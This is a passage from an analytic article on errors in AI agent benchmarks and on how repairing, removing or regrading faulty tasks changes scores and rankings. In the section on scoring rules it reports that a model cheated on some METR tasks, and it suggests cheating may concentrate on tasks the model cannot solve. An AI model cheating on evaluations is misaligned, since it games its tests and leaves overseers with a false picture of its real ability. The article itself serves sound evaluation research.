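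The faults also lower the strong system's score more, by 7.6 points compared with 1.6 for the weaker system, and no system can score above 92%. As scores approach 92%, readers may therefore mistake a limit of the graders for a limit of AI ability.

The pattern reverses for tasks that accept everything. If 8 of 100 tasks always pass, about 24% of the weakest system's recorded successes are wrong, compared with 0.4% of the strongest system's. A reviewer with limited time should read the failures of strong systems and the successes of weak ones.

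### A repair that raised scores by ten points

Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, measured the effect of repairing a benchmark by scoring the same agent before and after the repair. ELT-Bench has 100 data-engineering tasks. In each, an agent must extract data from several sources, load it into a warehouse, and transform it into specified tables. There are 203 of these tables across the benchmark, and a table passes only if every column the grader checks matches the reference.

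An agent using Claude Sonnet 3.5 had originally produced 2 correct tables. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same agent software produced 46, or 22.7%. Zanoli and colleagues then examined the 660 columns that had failed in 81 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for a database query that would reproduce each reference column, and a data engineer checked its reports and classified the causes:

| Cause of the mismatch | Columns |
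|---|---|
| Agent's error | 442 |
| Grading script too rigid | 156 |
| Ambiguous description | 32 |
| Wrong reference values | 30 |

One rigid check compared growth rates for each country's national product. The agent gave the rates as decimals and the reference gave them as percentages (0.0441 and 4.41 for Aruba), so all 178 values failed. One wrong reference was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user" but marked posts by two users with a reputation score of exactly 995, although hundreds of users had higher scores.

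The team repaired the script and removed the 30 columns with wrong references. The effects on the same agent were:

| Version | Tables passed, of 203 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.7% |
| Script repaired | 61 | 30.0% |
| Columns removed | 50 | 24.6% |
| Both | 66 | 32.5% |

In the paper, 82.7% of the 81 failed tasks contained a benchmark error, but the effect on scores is smaller than this figure suggests. Only 12 tasks had benchmark errors alone. In 55 others, the agent had also made mistakes, and many of their tables would therefore fail under any grader.

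After the repair, a second agent built on the same model rose from 20.2% to 32.5%, a gain of 12.3 points compared with 9.9 for the first agent. The unequal gains turned a gap between the two agents into a tie, which applying a single correction to both scores could not have done.

The audit covered only failed columns, so the score could hardly have fallen. Some of the repairs may have created false acceptances. A script that treats 0.0441 and 4.41 as equal will also pass an agent whose answer is wrong by a factor of 100.

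Zanoli and colleagues had three engineers compare a sample of columns with the reference, without seeing the scripts' verdicts. By majority vote, the engineers accepted all 20 sampled columns that only the repaired script passed, which is good evidence for the repair. But they also accepted 7 of the 15 sampled columns that both scripts failed. If that share held for all 474 such columns, the repaired script would still reject about 220 correct ones, more than the 156 that the repair changed from fail to pass. The sample is small, though, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 120 to 330. The team also reports that neither script agreed with the engineers on any of the 15, which is inconsistent because both scripts failed the eight that the engineers rejected. The engineers' verdicts also conflict with the team's earlier analysis, in which they attributed 442 of the 474 failures to the agent.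 A larger sample of these columns would show whether the score of 32.5% is still too low.

### A repair with little clear effect

For ScienceAgentBench-Verified, Moussa and colleagues fixed nine unclear instructions, two wrong reference programs and one redundant reference result. They tested Qwen3 models on the old and new versions, before and after training on D3-Gym. In "distilled" models, the training examples came from a larger model, and in "self-trained" models they came from the model itself. The scores are averages over three runs:

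| Model | Original | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 9.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, self-trained | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, self-trained | 18.9% | 19.3% |

Tu and colleagues cite these results as evidence that corrected scores move in both directions. Repairs can lower a score, for example by closing a loophole or adding a requirement to an instruction. But the only drop in these results is from 8.5% to 8.2%, a difference of one attempt out of 306 (102 tasks, three runs each).

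Some of the rises may not come from corrected verdicts either. The untrained Qwen3-32B reportedly solved 20.0% of the verified tasks in at least one of three runs, but no whole number of tasks out of 102 gives that percentage. Its percentages fit 100 tasks, with the same 45 successful attempts as before. The untrained 8B model's percentages fit 94 tasks, and the trained models' percentages fit all 102. If the untrained models were missing results for some tasks, they and the trained models were not scored on the same set of tasks.

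In the 8B results, a small change was still enough to affect the conclusion about distillation, which seemed to add two points on the original benchmark but nothing on the verified version. With so few successes, neither result is reliable. The repair matters more for the individual tasks, some of which had been unsolvable, than for these averages.

### Scores after removing flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues removed tasks instead of repairing them. Using the findings of their trace audit, they recalculated public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which appear to be percentage points. The rise depends heavily on whether the filter removes only tasks with major faults or also those with minor ones, as these systems show:

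| Benchmark and system | Original score (rank) | Major faults removed | Major and minor faults removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% (1st) | 84.1% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) |
| SWE-bench Verified: EPAM with Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% (5th) | 81.3% (7th) | 87.5% (13th) |
| SWE-bench Verified: Warp | 75.6% (11th) | 79.7% (15th) | 88.3% (4th) |
| Terminal-Bench 2: Codex with GPT-5.5 | 82.2% (1st) | 87.7% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) |
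| Terminal-Bench 2: ForgeCode with GPT-5.4 | 81.8% (3rd) | 84.9% (3rd) | 87.5% (7th) |
| Terminal-Bench 2: Terminus-KIRA with Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (11th) | 83.2% (9th) | 88.4% (4th) |

Warp drops four places under one filter and climbs seven under the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that audit findings can significantly affect rankings, but only 4.4 points separate the 15 SWE-bench Verified systems they list, so a small change in score can move a system several places.

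Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that neighbouring systems in the benchmark's top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each system's passes did. So a change in rank after a correction doesn't show that the new order is better, and may only mean that the benchmark couldn't separate the systems. They propose giving graded credit where a task produces a quantity that pass-or-fail tests discard, such as how fast a program runs.

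### Whether the gains come from selection

Removing tasks raises a score whenever the system did worse on those tasks than on the rest. If f is the share of tasks removed, the change is:

change in score = f / (1 − f) × (old score − pass rate on the removed tasks)

Suppose a system passes 75 of 100 tasks, and an auditor flags ten tasks as broken and removes them. If the system had passed only two of those ten, its score rises to 73 out of 90, or 81.1%. The score would rise by the same amount if the ten tasks were merely hard, so the gain can't show that the flags were right.

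The danger is greatest when the auditor has seen the agents fail. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that on most benchmarks the trace audit also flagged a substantial share of the tasks that the agent passed, sometimes more than the static audit did, which doesn't use the agents' results.

This rules out the extreme case but not a strong tendency. Suppose an agent passes 70 tasks, 14 of them flagged, and fails 30, 18 of them flagged. Many passed tasks have flags, but a failed task is three times as likely to have one. We would expect some link between failures and flags even with a perfect auditor, because broken graders cause failures. These counts alone can't show whether the difference comes from broken graders or from an auditor biased toward excusing the agent's failures.

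A better control would remove the same number of unflagged tasks with similar pass rates and compare the gains. This would show how much filtering out any hard tasks raises scores, but someone would still have to check the findings to learn which tasks were broken. Wang and colleagues had people review 25 of the trace audit's major findings on SWE-bench Verified, and the reviewers fully agreed with 23. That is good support for the smaller gain of about five points from removing tasks with major faults.

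The evidence for the larger gain is weaker. Reviewers fully agreed with only 63% of a sample of 30 minor findings from static audits. A competent developer can overcome a minor fault, so removing tasks with minor faults may also remove some of the benchmark's fair but difficult problems.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

Every correction so far assumes agreement on which outputs should pass. Without that agreement, the same model can get very different scores. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

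The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure lowers the estimate, counting it as a success raises it, and leaving it out gives an estimate in between. The effect is so large because METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of different lengths. If the curve is fairly flat near the 50% mark, a few changed verdicts can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%.

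More labels would not settle how to score attempts in which the model cheated. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do the work honestly should count them as failures. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. Benchmark developers should choose a scoring rule before seeing the results and publish the scores under the alternative rules alongside the main figure.

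### Repairing, removing or regrading

Each way of dealing with a faulty task has a different effect on older scores:

| Method | What older scores need | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the grading script | Regrading of saved outputs | The new script accepts wrong outputs |
| Repair the instruction | New attempts by every system | The task becomes easier or tests something else |
| Remove the task | Recalculation from results for each task | Hard but fair tasks disappear |
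| Regrade outputs by hand | The same review for every system | Only the reviewed system benefits |

When the right answer to a flawed task is clear, repairing the task is usually best because the benchmark can keep it. For *ScienceBoard-Verified*, a corrected set of tasks for agents that use scientific software, developers revised 37 of 169 tasks and removed one, according to *ScienceCUA* (2026). Fifteen revisions addressed ambiguous instructions, 12 wrong tasks or answers, and 10 graders that rejected valid methods or output formats.

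Removal is better when nobody can establish the right answer. Before dropping the 30 columns from ELT-Bench, Zanoli and colleagues had three engineers write queries for those columns without seeing the reference or the auditor's proposed answer. On average, two engineers got the same result for only 57.8% of the columns, and the engineers matched the auditor's proposal for 36.7%. Replacing the old references with the auditor's answers would still have left doubtful references in the benchmark.

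The team kept the 32 ambiguous columns, arguing that agents should be able to handle ambiguity. That is hard to defend for a column such as matches won in "the 2010 season", since a football season covers parts of two years. The agent chose 2009/2010, but the reference matched 2010/2011. An agent that cannot ask for clarification can only guess, so accepting both readings would have been fairer.

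Removal also makes it easy to improve a score by choosing what to leave out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They published the evidence for every finding and reported scores under fixed rules instead of releasing their own cleaned leaderboard.

Manual regrading suits a single careful study, as with CORE-Bench, but a reviewed score is not comparable with an unreviewed one. If reviewers change enough of a new system's failures to passes to raise its score by five points, but don't review the old system's failures, the new system gains a five-point advantage from the review alone. Reviewers should see both passes and failures from both systems, without knowing which system produced them.

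Developers who correct a benchmark can run several older systems on both versions to make old and new scores comparable. Suppose an older system scored 60% on the original version and 68% on the repaired one, and a new system scores 75% on the repaired version. The new system's improvement is 7 points, not the 15 points found by comparing its score with the older system's original score. Running only one older system on both versions isn't enough because repairs raise some systems' scores more than others', as the two ELT-Bench agents showed.
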